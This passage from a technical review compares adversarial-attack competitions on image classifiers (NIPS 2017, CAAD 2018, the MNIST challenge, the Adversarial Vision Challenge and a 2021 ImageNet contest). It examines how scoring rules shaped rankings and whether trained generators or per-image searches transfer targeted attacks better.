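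A later test by Dong and colleagues qualifies the remark about transfer. Targeted attacks did transfer, but only to undefended networks and only with a much larger change to the image. They raised ε to 48, three times the competition's maximum, and attacked six networks together for 20 steps. The attack reached the target on 11.4% to 17.6% of images against undefended networks outside those six, but on less than 1% against adversarially trained ones.

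Other teams had similar experiences. FatFingers built attacks on ten networks separately and found that they rarely reached the target on any other network. The team then attacked an ensemble and compared two ways of combining its members. If p₁, …, p_M are the probabilities that M networks give the target, averaging the probabilities and averaging the losses give

−log((1/M) Σ pᵢ) and −(1/M) Σ log pᵢ.

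FatFingers found that averaging the losses worked better, probably because this focuses the attack on networks it has not yet fooled. If one network gives the target a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.001, averaging the probabilities makes the gradient for the second network's target logit only a tenth as large as the first's. Averaging the losses makes it about 100 times as large. FatFingers also dropped networks from the ensemble while their losses were low, which left more time for the difficult ones.

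Sangxia used random rotations, scalings and other distortions in its untargeted attack but removed them from the targeted one because they severely reduced success, even on the networks it attacked directly. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k reports a similar problem with smoothed gradients. Smoothing sometimes lowered the success of the targeted entry, which placed ninth, but did not harm the untargeted entry, which placed fifth.

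The time limit probably explains part of this. The organisers' single-step baseline took 17 seconds per batch, and their 20-step baseline took 127. If both used the same network, each extra step took about 5.8 seconds, and a program could run about 84 steps on one network within the limit. TSAIL's rate of 100 gradients in 392 seconds would allow about 128. Both figures are far below the 300 steps that later made targeted transfer work. Attacking an ensemble also divides the available steps among its members.

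The missing steps matter for random resizing, which needed about 100 steps to transfer in the *CAAD 2018* tests. Even against an adversarially trained network in the attack's own ensemble, the attack succeeded 17.9% of the time after 10 steps and 91.7% after 1,000. A team limited to a few steps therefore had good reason to reject random distortions.

### How the pool of defences decides the ranking

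Because every defence has equal weight, an attack's rank depends on which defences are submitted. If attack A succeeds on 90% of images against weak defences and never against strong ones, while attack B succeeds on 50% against either kind, A ranks above B only if enough of the defences are weak.

| Pool of defences | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Three weak, two strong | 54% | 50% |
| Two weak, two strong | 45% | 50% |

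Removing one weak defence reverses the ranking of the two attacks, although neither has changed. If w is the share of weak defences, A scores 0.9w and wins only if w is above 5/9.

Near-copies of the same defence make this worse. If ten teams submit the same public network with slightly different preprocessing, an attack that beats the network scores ten times. In the 2017 competition, many entrants could start from the same few adversarially trained networks, because training a new one on ImageNet took a lot of compute. The average score therefore measures success against the defences entrants chose to submit, which may differ from those an attacker would meet elsewhere.

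The same dependence affects the defences' scores. TSAIL also won the defence track, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Its entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, a network that removes adversarial changes before classification. Liao and colleagues trained the denoisers on images from 14 attacks. Most of these were iterative attacks on ensembles, which were also the most common kind of attack entered. They suggest adding images from attack generators to the training set. The 95.3% average also included targeted attacks, which often leave the label unchanged when they miss their target.

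### Average and worst-case scores

After the competition, the organisers also computed each entry's result against its hardest opponent. For an untargeted attack, this is its lowest success rate against any one defence. The next table compares the averages and minimums for the top five untargeted entries.

| Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 |
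| Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 |
| Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 |
| iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 |
| toshi-k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 |

The averages are within 2.6 percentage points of each other, but the minimums are spread over more than 20. Sangxia had the highest worst-case score of all entries, while the overall winner ranked only fourth among these five on that measure. Sangxia's entry would arguably be the better choice for attacking one unknown defence, since it scores half a point lower than the winner on average but 20 points higher in the worst case.

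The difference was even larger among defences. TSAIL's defence labelled only 11.8% of images correctly against the attack that fooled it most often. Rafael Moraes's entry had the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, but finished 24th with an average of 87.2%.

Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence, so a worst-case ranking would have tied all 65 entries. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the defence was good. A broken classifier that returns the same label for every image would keep all targeted attacks' scores close to zero, but in the untargeted track it would give nearly every attack full marks.

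Some good defences stopped the winning targeted attack, however. Even after 1,000 steps in the *CAAD 2018* tests, it never produced the target class against TSAIL's own denoiser and almost never did so against the second-placed defence. That defence randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. Without this preprocessing, the white-box attack on that network succeeded for 96.4% of images.

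An attack's worst-case score also depends on the pool of defences, because adding defences can lower it but never raise it. Near-copies have little effect, though, since submitting the same defence ten times leaves the minimum unchanged. The average and the minimum measure different things, and a table of each attack's result against each defence would let readers compute either.

### Which attacks the rules favoured

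The rules for the targeted track put single-target generators at a disadvantage, because the organisers assigned a target to each image. The changing perturbation budget, ε, was a smaller obstacle. The rules allowed any whole number from 4 to 16, although the organisers drew only four values. A per-image attack could adjust its step size to the budget. A generator could clip its output to the given ε, but its pattern might work better at some budgets than at others.

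The time limit favoured generators, because it counted only the time spent on the test images and left out any training beforehand.

iwiwi, a team from the company Preferred Networks, made use of this in the untargeted track. Its generator placed fourth with a run time of 76 seconds, while the other four leading attacks took between 421 and 497. Its members trained it against eight classifiers, and Akiba, in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, reports that they used 128 graphics processors. To handle the changing budget, the generator produced 13 perturbations at once, one for each allowed ε, and the program used the one that matched.

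Akiba attributes the attack's speed to running the network only forward. But Kurakin and colleagues report that the generator also took as input a gradient from an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which the team called a gradient hint. Computing this hint requires a forward and a backward pass through that classifier for each image, so the entry needed a surrogate at attack time even though it was a trained generator.

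The generator's images had patterns resembling jigsaw pieces, and many classifiers labelled them "jigsaw puzzle". In the targeted track, these images would have scored only when the assigned target was "jigsaw puzzle", so the generator's fourth place is not evidence that it could have reached arbitrary targets.

iwiwi's place also depended on the scoring rule. One participant ranked the attacks with a method similar to PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, and put iwiwi first. Akiba takes this to mean that the attack worked especially well against the best defences. On worst-case score, however, iwiwi came last among the top five, so at least one defence resisted it well.

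No published account describes a generator-based entry in the targeted track. The entries placed first, second, third and ninth were all per-image attacks. The fourth- and fifth-placed teams did not describe their methods in the joint report, but their run times were close to the limit, which suggests that they also used iterative attacks. The 2017 results therefore cannot be used to compare the two approaches on targeted attacks.

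### What changed in CAAD 2018

CAAD 2018 reused the format but fixed the perturbation budget at ε = 32, twice the previous maximum, and entrants knew this in advance. Programs had 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, or one second per image instead of five, but ran on a faster graphics card. Entrants could also build on the 2017 programs, which the earlier rules had required teams to publish.

*CAAD 2018* describes the entries that won both attack tracks and came third in the defence track. The team first submitted the 2017 winner's untargeted attack, cut from 10 steps to seven to meet the new limit, and placed seventh in a development round. It then switched to a generator trained for budgets up to 16 and doubled the generator's output to fill the new budget. Doubling is crude, but a larger change usually causes more errors when any wrong label counts.

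In the team's own tests on the 1,000 public images, the generator caused errors on 100% of images against the best 2017 defence and 99.9% against the runner-up. The seven-step momentum attack caused errors on 69.9% and 71.5% against the same defences, respectively. The comparison is fair under the competition's rules, but it is between a generator trained for a long time in advance and a search that had to stop after seven steps.

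Teams that enter both tracks know one of the attacks their defence will face, as this team did. Its defence kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, reducing 256 levels to four. The team expected this to remove changes of at most 32, but a value near the edge of a level can still cross into the next one. If values were evenly spread and every change were the full 32, about half would cross. The team's own generator caused errors on 98.0% of images against this defence.

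The team then added random noise and a rule that returned the second most likely label whenever the most likely was "jigsaw puzzle". The rule raised accuracy against the team's generator from 23.8% to 42.0% but did not change the results against the other two attacks tested. The team acknowledges that the rule was possible only because it knew exactly which attack it had submitted.

In the targeted track, the team had no trained generator for arbitrary targets and lacked the resources to train one, so it improved the momentum attack. It smoothed the gradient and passed the image through random resizing and padding. The table shows targeted success rates after 10 steps. AdvResV2 is the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and the last two columns show results against the best defences from 2017.

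| Attack | Inception-v3 | AdvResV2 | NASNet | Denoiser | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothed gradient | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Smoothing made the largest difference, although toshi-k had found in 2017 that it could hurt targeted attacks. The larger budget may explain the change, since smoothing restricts the perturbation and an attack with a small ε needs that freedom. The team calls the effect poorly understood. The random resizing results in the last column also need careful interpretation, because those attacks optimised through the same preprocessing that the defence used. All four attacks stayed at or below 0.15% against the two defences that the team designed itself.

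For its final entry, the team attacked five adversarially trained networks and left out Inception-v3 because it no longer expected defenders to use it. It also applied the random resizing only half the time, to increase success on the networks it attacked directly. Even though its attack transferred, the team still tried to guess which defences it would face.

The table also shows a ranking that depends on the pool. Against Inception-v3 and AdvResV2 alone, plain momentum averages 93.6% and the combined attack 85.4%. When NASNet and the two 2017 defences are added, plain momentum falls to 37.5% and the combined attack to 67.4%. If the mix of defences within each group stayed the same, plain momentum would have the higher average only if the pool contained nearly seven times as many entries like the first two as like the other three.

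## Competitions with a fixed model, a smallest-change score or human judges

In the 2017 competition, an attack's score depended on which defences the other teams submitted. The MNIST challenge, also held in 2017, tested every attack on a single model. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge kept the pool of defences but scored each attack by how small a change it needed. In a 2021 contest on ImageNet, human judges decided the final score.

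### The MNIST challenge

MNIST is a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, published the architecture and training code of an adversarially trained digit classifier but kept its weights secret. Entrants altered the 10,000 test digits, changing no pixel by more than ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and emailed the result. The organisers checked the limit, which ruled out unrestricted images such as Tsai's, and ranked the attacks by the classifier's remaining accuracy:

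remaining accuracy = (1/10,000) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ],

where yᵢ is the true digit. A lower score is better for the attacker. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN placed first with 92.76% accuracy, which is easy to misread as a success rate. The classifier labelled 9,276 of the altered digits correctly and 724 incorrectly.

The ranking counted any wrong digit as a success, so it was untargeted, even though Xiao and colleagues mostly present AdvGAN as a targeted attack. If the rules had assigned each digit a target, the same file could have scored at most 7.24%, and probably much less, because an error could produce any of nine wrong labels.

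The leaderboard for attackers without the weights included these entries:

| Attack | Surrogate | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Not listed | 92.76% |
| PGD | Three adversarially trained copies | 93.54% |
| Single step, Carlini–Wagner loss | A model from another study | 94.36% |
| Single step, Carlini–Wagner loss | Ordinary public network | 96.08% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | Ordinary public network | 96.81% |
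| PGD, cross-entropy | Adversarially trained public network | 97.79% |

AdvGAN's entry arrived on 25 September 2017, eleven days after the organisers extended the deadline, and no other entry beat it before the leaderboard closed on 15 October. It caused 724 errors, 78 more than the best PGD entry. Even if the two attacks never fooled the classifier on the same digit, which is the worst case for AdvGAN, McNemar's test gives z = 78/√(724 + 646) ≈ 2.1, so the lead is probably not due to chance.

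AdvGAN's 0.78-point lead could easily be due to the surrogates, though. PGD left 97.79% accuracy with one adversarially trained network and 93.54% with three, a difference of 4.25 points. Unless we know AdvGAN's surrogate, its first place is weak evidence that a generator does better than a per-image search.

A later attack caused more errors, but not under the contest's rules, because it needs the model's loss for every trial image and entrants received only labels. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) use only the victim's loss to estimate the sign of each gradient entry. Their method, SignHunter, starts with a random pattern of increases and decreases, reverses the whole pattern, and keeps the reversal only if the loss rises. It then tries the same on each half of the pixels, each quarter, and so on, which takes at most 2,047 reversals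 for the 784 pixels of a digit. SignHunter reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to 91.47%, causing 129 more errors than AdvGAN.

After the board closed, the organisers released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. Tsai's figure for the best per-image attack, PGD with 50 random restarts, corresponds to 89.62% remaining accuracy on this board. By August 2021, the best entry had lowered accuracy to 88.00%, only 162 more errors after almost four years of further work.

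These results also make AdvGAN's lead in a white-box test look less impressive. Xiao and colleagues report that the network's accuracy was 88.93% under AdvGAN, 91.69% under a slower optimisation-based attack and 93.66% under PGD. They used the public version of the network, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. But their PGD result resembles that of a run without restarts, and on the leaderboard restarts alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, more than half of AdvGAN's 4.7-point lead over PGD.

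A fixed model also lets entrants tune an attack to that model and its test digits. The organisers returned the label for every submitted digit, so an entrant could send several files and combine the versions that worked. For example, two files with 700 errors each, 400 of them on the same digits, would merge into one file with 1,000 errors, lowering the remaining accuracy from 93% to 90% without any improvement in the attack. On the white-box board, merging runs with different settings lowered the remaining accuracy for one method from 88.79% to 88.56%. Another entry chose the most promising wrong label for each digit, which an attacker cannot do when the rules assign the target.

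### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest with separate tracks for defences, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. The photographs measured 64 × 64 pixels and came from 200 classes. For each photograph, an attack could send a defence up to 1,000 images and see only the label the defence gave each one. The attack had 90 seconds per photograph, 18 times the 2017 limit on the same type of graphics card.

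In the targeted track, the attack received a target class for each photograph. There was no ε. The score was

score(a) = median of ‖x′ − x‖₂ over every pairing of a photograph with one of the five best defences,

where ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the Euclidean, or L2, distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Lower is better. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*, a failed attack received the distance from the photograph to a uniform grey image.

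Suppose two attacks get these distances on nine pairings, with failures in brackets:

| Attack | Distances | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, (26), (28), (29), (31) | 7 | 15.4 |
| B | 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 9 | 9.6 |

A wins even though it fails on four of the nine pairings and B never fails. If A also failed on the pairing with distance 7 and received 25 for it, its median would rise from 7 to 25. The penalty for a failure therefore hardly matters until about half of the pairings fail, when it determines the score.

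An entrant could exploit this by ignoring two of the five defences. An attack that always succeeded against the other three would fail on 40% of the pairings. Its score would be the distance within which about five-sixths of its successes fell, however badly it did against the two it ignored. The 2017 average would have counted all those failures.

Using only the five best defences stops entrants from gaining points against many weak ones. But the organisers chose these five for their resistance to untargeted attacks, so the five may not have been the hardest to push towards an assigned class.

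The rules also required a defence to give the same label to the same image every time and barred it from storing earlier queries. In the contest's proposal, which has the same title, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) explain that a defence could otherwise memorise the unaltered photograph and give its label to any similar image. If a defence crashed on a valid image, the attack counted as successful, whereas in 2017 a defence that crashed dropped out of the scoring.

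Development scores came from 200 photographs, and entrants could submit five times a day, so they could tune their attacks to those photographs. For the final round, the organisers used 500 secret photographs, though the exact number is a little uncertain. Brendel and colleagues mention only 600 test photographs in total, but 500 new ones plus 200 different ones in each of two earlier evaluations would make 900.

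The organisers estimated that testing each of 100 attacks against each of 100 defences would take up to 925 days on one graphics card. They instead tested all entries on ten photographs, dropped the worse half, and repeated this with more photographs until ten attacks and ten defences remained. This cut the estimate to 82 days, but an attack could be eliminated after ten photographs.

### How the best targeted entries used their queries

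The top three teams in the targeted track all optimised each image separately and used surrogate models, including adversarially trained ones. They differed mostly in how much they relied on queries.

The winners, Petuum-CMU, trained a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 adversarially and averaged their logits. They ran three gradient-based attacks on this pair, tried the resulting images on the defence and kept the successful one closest to the original. The published algorithm checks only three candidates per photograph, so it would need very few of the 1,000 queries. The team found that attacks transferred best from surrogates that balanced ordinary accuracy against robustness, which agrees with later results by Springer and colleagues on slightly robust surrogates.

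JeromeR, the team that placed third, used 11 surrogates and two attacks, giving 22 directions for changing each photograph. In each direction, the team used queries to find the shortest distance at which the defence returned the target label, then refined the best result. This method won the untargeted track, but in the targeted track it often found no successful image. In those cases, the team submitted a training photograph of the target class. Such a photograph may well be further from the original than a plain grey image is, but the median doesn't reflect how large these distances are as long as they occur on fewer than half of the pairings.

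A generator could have supplied directions in the same way, since it outputs one perturbation per image and target. An entrant could then have used queries to find the smallest multiple of that perturbation that still worked, but none of the three teams tried this.

The second-placed team, ttbrunner, relied most on queries. Its method, which Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) describe in *Guessing Smart*, extends the Boundary Attack. That attack works backwards:

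1. Start with a photograph of the target class and blend it with the original until the label is about to change.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. Take a small step towards the original, and keep the new image only if the defence still returns the target label.
4. Repeat until the queries run out.

The attacker has a successful image throughout and uses the queries to bring it closer to the original. Most random steps fail, however. Brunner and colleagues therefore replaced independent noise for each pixel with smooth noise patterns, because many defences filter out fine detail. They also moved each random direction η towards a surrogate's gradient:

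direction = (1 − w) · η + w · g,

where g is the part of the gradient that points sideways, scaled to the same length as η. They set w = 0.5 and used two networks that the organisers had provided, one of them adversarially trained. The table shows their medians against the five best defences:

| Version of the Boundary Attack | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.2 |
| With smooth noise | 15.1 |
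| With smooth noise and surrogate gradients | 9.5 |

Even a poor surrogate is useful, partly because random directions are usually much worse. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so the cosine between a random direction and the best one is typically only about 1/√12,288, or 0.009. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 to the best direction would be a weak guide for a transfer attack. Mixed equally with random noise, it still gives a cosine of about 0.07, roughly eight times the typical random value. A wrong gradient wastes some queries, but the attacker can see which steps fail and discard them, whereas a plain transfer attack gives no such feedback.

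Brunner and colleagues also tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets, attacking Inception-v3. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the image the target label and the image's L2 distance from the original was below 25.89. The mask in the table concentrates the random steps on regions where the current image differs most from the original. The team had no time to add the mask to its competition entry.

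| Attack | Success after 1,000 queries | Success after 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD transfer attack | 8% | 9% |
| Original Boundary Attack | 3% | 33% |
| With smooth noise | 8% | 57% |
| With smooth noise and mask | 9% | 80% |
| With all three additions | 10% | 85% |

At the competition's limit of 1,000 queries, the full method was barely ahead of PGD. Its advantage came later, as it kept improving with more queries. After 15,000 queries, the surrogate gradients had added only five points, much less than in the competition. This test used an ordinary network as the surrogate, and Brunner and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger in the competition because the pair of surrogates used there was stronger. A good surrogate therefore matters even when queries are available, and Petuum-CMU won with good surrogates and perhaps hardly any queries.

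The changes were large by the standards of ImageNet transfer tests. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as in Brunner and colleagues' ImageNet test, changing every value in a 64 × 64 image by 16/255 gives an L2 distance of 6.96. If the competition used the same scale, the second-placed entry's median of 9.5 is larger than any change within ε = 16. In the untargeted track, random guessing with smooth noise had a median of 4.28 and would have placed in the top ten.

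Brendel and colleagues noticed dog faces and parts of a pizza in the targeted perturbations against the winning defences. Earlier studies had found similar pictures of the target class in the output of generators, but here per-image searches seem to have produced them, perhaps because the defences were hard to fool in any other way.

### The 2021 contest with human judges

Alibaba's (2019) challenge at the IJCAI conference reused the tracks of the 2017 competition: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. A later contest with organisers from the same company had no targeted track. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) defines success as any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y.

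The organisers selected 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the attacked models classified correctly and used 5,000 in each of three stages. In the first two stages, teams submitted altered images for automatic scoring without knowing which models they were attacking. The second stage lasted seven days and replaced the first stage's three models with larger ones, including a transformer, so that attacks tuned to those three might fail. In the final stage, teams submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on private photographs.

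The rules set no limit on the change, but the machine score multiplied the success rate s by two measures of image quality:

machine score = 100 · s · √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) · √(1 − 2(LPIPS − 0.2)).

LPIPS values below 0.2 counted as 0.2, and those above 0.7 as 0.7. The organisers added LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures that are hard for classifiers.

The use of FID has an odd consequence for generators. Putting the values that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured at ε = 16 into this formula gives the highest machine score each attack could have reached if it had fooled the models on every image:

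| Attack | Type | Highest possible machine score |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (DI) | Per-image | 81.8 |
| Momentum (MI) | Per-image | 79.0 |
| GAP | Generator | 47.3 |
| TTP | Generator | 0 |
| BIA | Generator | 0 |
| CDA | Generator | 0 |

FID depends on which images are used, so scores in the contest would have differed somewhat. But the last three generators have FID values above 200, partly because of repetition across photographs that human judges wouldn't notice. They would probably have been eliminated before the human stage unless the organisers' experts had selected them. The top ten teams by machine score advanced automatically, and the experts selected another ten from the teams ranked below them.

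In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original. If a majority thought that its meaning had changed, it scored zero. Otherwise it scored its average quality mark divided by 5:

final score = sum over successful images of (1 if the meaning is unchanged, else 0) · (average mark)/5.

The highest possible total was 5,000. The published scale runs from level 1 (best quality) to level 5 (worst), but higher marks increase the score in the formula, so the organisers must have reversed the scale for scoring.

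The next table combines the published scores with results that the teams reported. The average mark counts images whose meaning changed as zero. The final score is 1,000 times the average mark times the success rate. AdvRandom reported average marks for itself and GoodAdv, so their success rates are calculated from this formula. The other two average marks are calculated from the reported success rates.

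| Team | Machine score, stage two | Success rate, final stage | Average mark | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 74.9 | 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 57.3 | 92% | 2.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 63.3 | Not reported | Not reported | 1,861 |
| Advers | 66.3 | 95% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 56.4 | 78% | 2.3 | 1,805 |

Human judging changed the order of these five. Advers fell from second on machine score to fourth, and GoodAdv rose from fourth to second. Chen, Mao and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's place to the good visual quality of its images. But GoodAdv had lower marks than the winner and about 700 more successes, so its high success rate seems to have mattered at least as much.

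The score rewards changing each image only as much as necessary. AdvRandom used the combined update of momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing. It divided its available networks into two groups, built each image on one group and tested it on the other. It tried budgets from ε = 4 to ε = 64 and stopped once the second group gave the true class a probability below 1%. The second group substitutes for the victim, whose output the attacker can't see. A targeted version could stop when the second group predicts the target class, but it would probably stop too early more often because targeted images transfer less reliably.

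Few of the leading teams made the unrestricted changes that the rules allowed. Advers tried many methods in the first stage and chose an ordinary perturbation with ε = 32 because it got a higher machine score. fangzheng00 stayed within ε = 16. GoodAdv instead altered the frequencies in each photograph, concentrating on fine detail that people notice less. All five teams optimised each image separately, and none trained a generator.

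An attacker in this contest could also choose easy mistakes. If a classifier confuses two similar dog breeds, a small change is enough to cause a wrong label, and the judges will still see the same dog. The checks on meaning and quality don't prevent this. Assigning an unrelated target class would prevent it without changing the judges' work.

### Rules compared

The table sets these designs beside the targeted track of the 2017 competition.

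| Contest | Access to the models | Target rule | Budget | Score | Open or secret models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017, targeted track | None | Assigned class | ε from 4 to 16 | Average success over all defences | Other teams' defences secret during the contest |
| MNIST challenge, first board | Labels returned for each submitted file | Any wrong label | ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Remaining accuracy of one model | Architecture and training code open, weights secret until October 2017 |
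| Adversarial Vision Challenge, targeted track | 1,000 label queries per image | Assigned class | No limit on distance | Median L2 distance over the five best defences | Secret, with three open baseline models |
| Unrestricted ImageNet contest, 2021 | Machine scores in the first two stages | Any wrong label | No limit on distance | Successes weighted by human judgements of meaning and quality | Secret during the contest |

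## Generators and per-image attacks compared under the same measures

The competitions did not settle whether trained generators or per-image searches more often make an unknown network assign an image to a chosen class. Several research groups have since tested both on the same images, victim networks and target classes. Generators won the first tests by very large margins, but in later ones good per-image attacks did as well or better. Much of the difference between the earlier and later results comes from how long the per-image searches ran and which surrogate network they used.

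### The first claims for generators

Naseer and colleagues made the strongest early claim with their generator, TTP. They chose ten target classes, including grey owl, hippopotamus and fire truck, and perturbed 49,950 ImageNet photographs towards each at ε = 16. They ran the other attacks with the default settings of the original implementations. The table shows some of their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

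| Attack | Type | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI) | Per-image | 1.6% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Random resizing (DI) | Per-image | 9.1% | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Po+Trip | Per-image | 12.0% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| GAP | Generator | 58.5% | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| TTP | Generator | 78.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% |

With VGG-19 as the surrogate and a wide ResNet as the victim, TTP reached the target class on 32.6% of images and Po+Trip on 2.0%. The claim of a 16-fold advantage comes from this comparison.

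The default settings date from a time when targeted attacks typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Po+Trip reached 54.7% on DenseNet-121 with 300 steps. Those tests used the assigned targets instead of the ten classes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, replacing Po+Trip's 19.4% with 54.7% would cut TTP's 62-point lead on that victim by more than half.

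In a smaller test, with 450 images per target, Naseer and colleagues compared TTP with a stronger per-image attack, an extended version of the Feature Distribution Attack, which trains auxiliary classifiers on labelled images. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the extended attack reached 48.3% and TTP reached 84.4%. From VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, the extended attack reached 6.0% and TTP reached 48.3%. Of these tests, this one comes closest to giving both kinds of attack training data, but Zhao and colleagues list the Feature Distribution Attack among the methods that researchers had tested with too few steps.

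Ten classes are also a small sample. On VGG-16, TTP's success rate ranged from 56.7% for grey owl to 94.9% for hippopotamus. The standard deviation across the ten classes was about 12 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of the mean over all classes. Naseer and colleagues repeated the test with 100 targets, but without any per-image attacks. Averaged over four victim models, TTP's success rate fell from 79.7% to 74.3% and GAP's from 64.2% to 52.6%.

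Yang and colleagues stopped the momentum attack after 10 steps and random resizing after 20, but they ran the logit attack for its full 300. Too few steps therefore can't explain why, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16, C-GSP led the logit attack by 51.1% to 3.2% on eight target classes and by 29.1% to 2.0% on the assigned targets.

A different surrogate might have narrowed the gaps between generators and per-image attacks. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the logit attack transferred far worse from Inception-v3 than from ResNet-50. A better per-image attack might have narrowed the gaps too. CFM with Everywhere averaged 26.8% from Inception-v3, close to C-GSP's 29.1%, but the two averages cover different victim models, so they don't show which attack is stronger.

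### A longer search closes most of the gap

Zhao and colleagues responded to the claims made for TTP by comparing it with the logit attack on 1,000 images, with the same ten targets, ε = 16 and enough steps for the search to converge. They used either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different sizes as surrogates.

| Surrogate → victim | TTP | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
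| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| Four ResNets → DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| Four ResNets → VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| Average | 85.2% | 86.4% |

TTP led by 4.9 points with one surrogate, but the logit attack led by 7.3 points with four. Their overall averages are close, and the logit attack is ahead only because both settings count equally.

A per-image search may gain more from extra surrogates because it overfits when it uses only one. TTP trains on thousands of photographs, which already reduces some of this overfitting, so it may benefit less from adding surrogates. The test doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the difficulty of training one generator against four networks.

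### Newer searches on the same ten targets

Zeng and colleagues repeated the ten-target test with six newer or improved per-image attacks, adding Everywhere to each and running them for 200 steps. They downloaded ten ready-made TTP generators and trained their own C-GSP generator for the ten classes. ResNet-50 was the surrogate throughout, and ε was 16.

| Attack | Average | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Swin | Inception-v3 |
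|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM with Everywhere | 75.5% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| TTP | 59.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 44.6% | 39.8% |
| SupHigh with Everywhere | 57.9% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 39.4% | 19.0% |
| Logit with Everywhere | 53.9% | 83.1% | 74.0% | 35.8% | 22.8% |
| C-GSP | 47.3% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 34.4% | 30.1% |

CFM with Everywhere beat TTP on every victim, by between 14 and 19 points. None of the other five per-image attacks matched TTP's average.

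Some of these rankings depend on which victims are tested. On DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, the two victims in the 2021 test, SupHigh with Everywhere averages 86.5% and TTP averages 77.5%. TTP has the higher average across all four victims because it does about twice as well on Inception-v3 and somewhat better on Swin. Zhao and colleagues' choice of two easy convolutional victims therefore favored per-image attacks.

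CFM probably beats TTP even without Everywhere. CFM alone averaged 60.9% over the same four victim models with random targets, compared with TTP's 59.8% on the ten fixed classes, which are usually a little easier.

### Halving the budget

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared generators with per-image attacks at ε = 8 and ε = 16. Their method, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), starts from an adversarial image produced by 160 steps of an ordinary per-image attack. It then takes a few more steps that strengthen features of the target class in one of the surrogate's middle layers and weaken features of the original class. The result is a weighted average of the images along the way, with each image weighted 0.8 times as much as the next. On random targets, AaF raised the logit attack's success rate from 9.1% to 18.7% when images made on ResNet-50 were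 tested on Inception-v3.

The table shows the ten-target results, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| ε | Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 39.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 64.9% |
| 16 | Logit with AaF | 23.2% | 78.8% | 75.2% | 59.1% |
| 16 | C-GSP | 30.1% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 51.5% |
| 8 | TTP | 5.7% | 38.6% | 44.2% | 29.5% |
| 8 | Logit with AaF | 2.7% | 44.8% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
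| 8 | C-GSP | 0.4% | 8.3% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

At ε = 16, TTP's lead over the logit attack comes almost entirely from Inception-v3, since the two are within a point of each other on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. At ε = 8, TTP leads by only 3 points on Inception-v3 and trails by more than 6 on DenseNet-121. SupHigh with AaF, the best per-image attack in the study, averages 60.9% at ε = 16 and 33.0% at ε = 8, so it is also behind TTP at the larger budget and ahead at the smaller one.

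The plain logit attack shows the same pattern. At ε = 8, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it beat TTP by 44.5% to 37.5% on DenseNet-121 and tied with it on VGG-16. With four ResNets as surrogates, it beat TTP by 92.6% to 63.2% on DenseNet-121 and by 87.0% to 66.2% on VGG-16.

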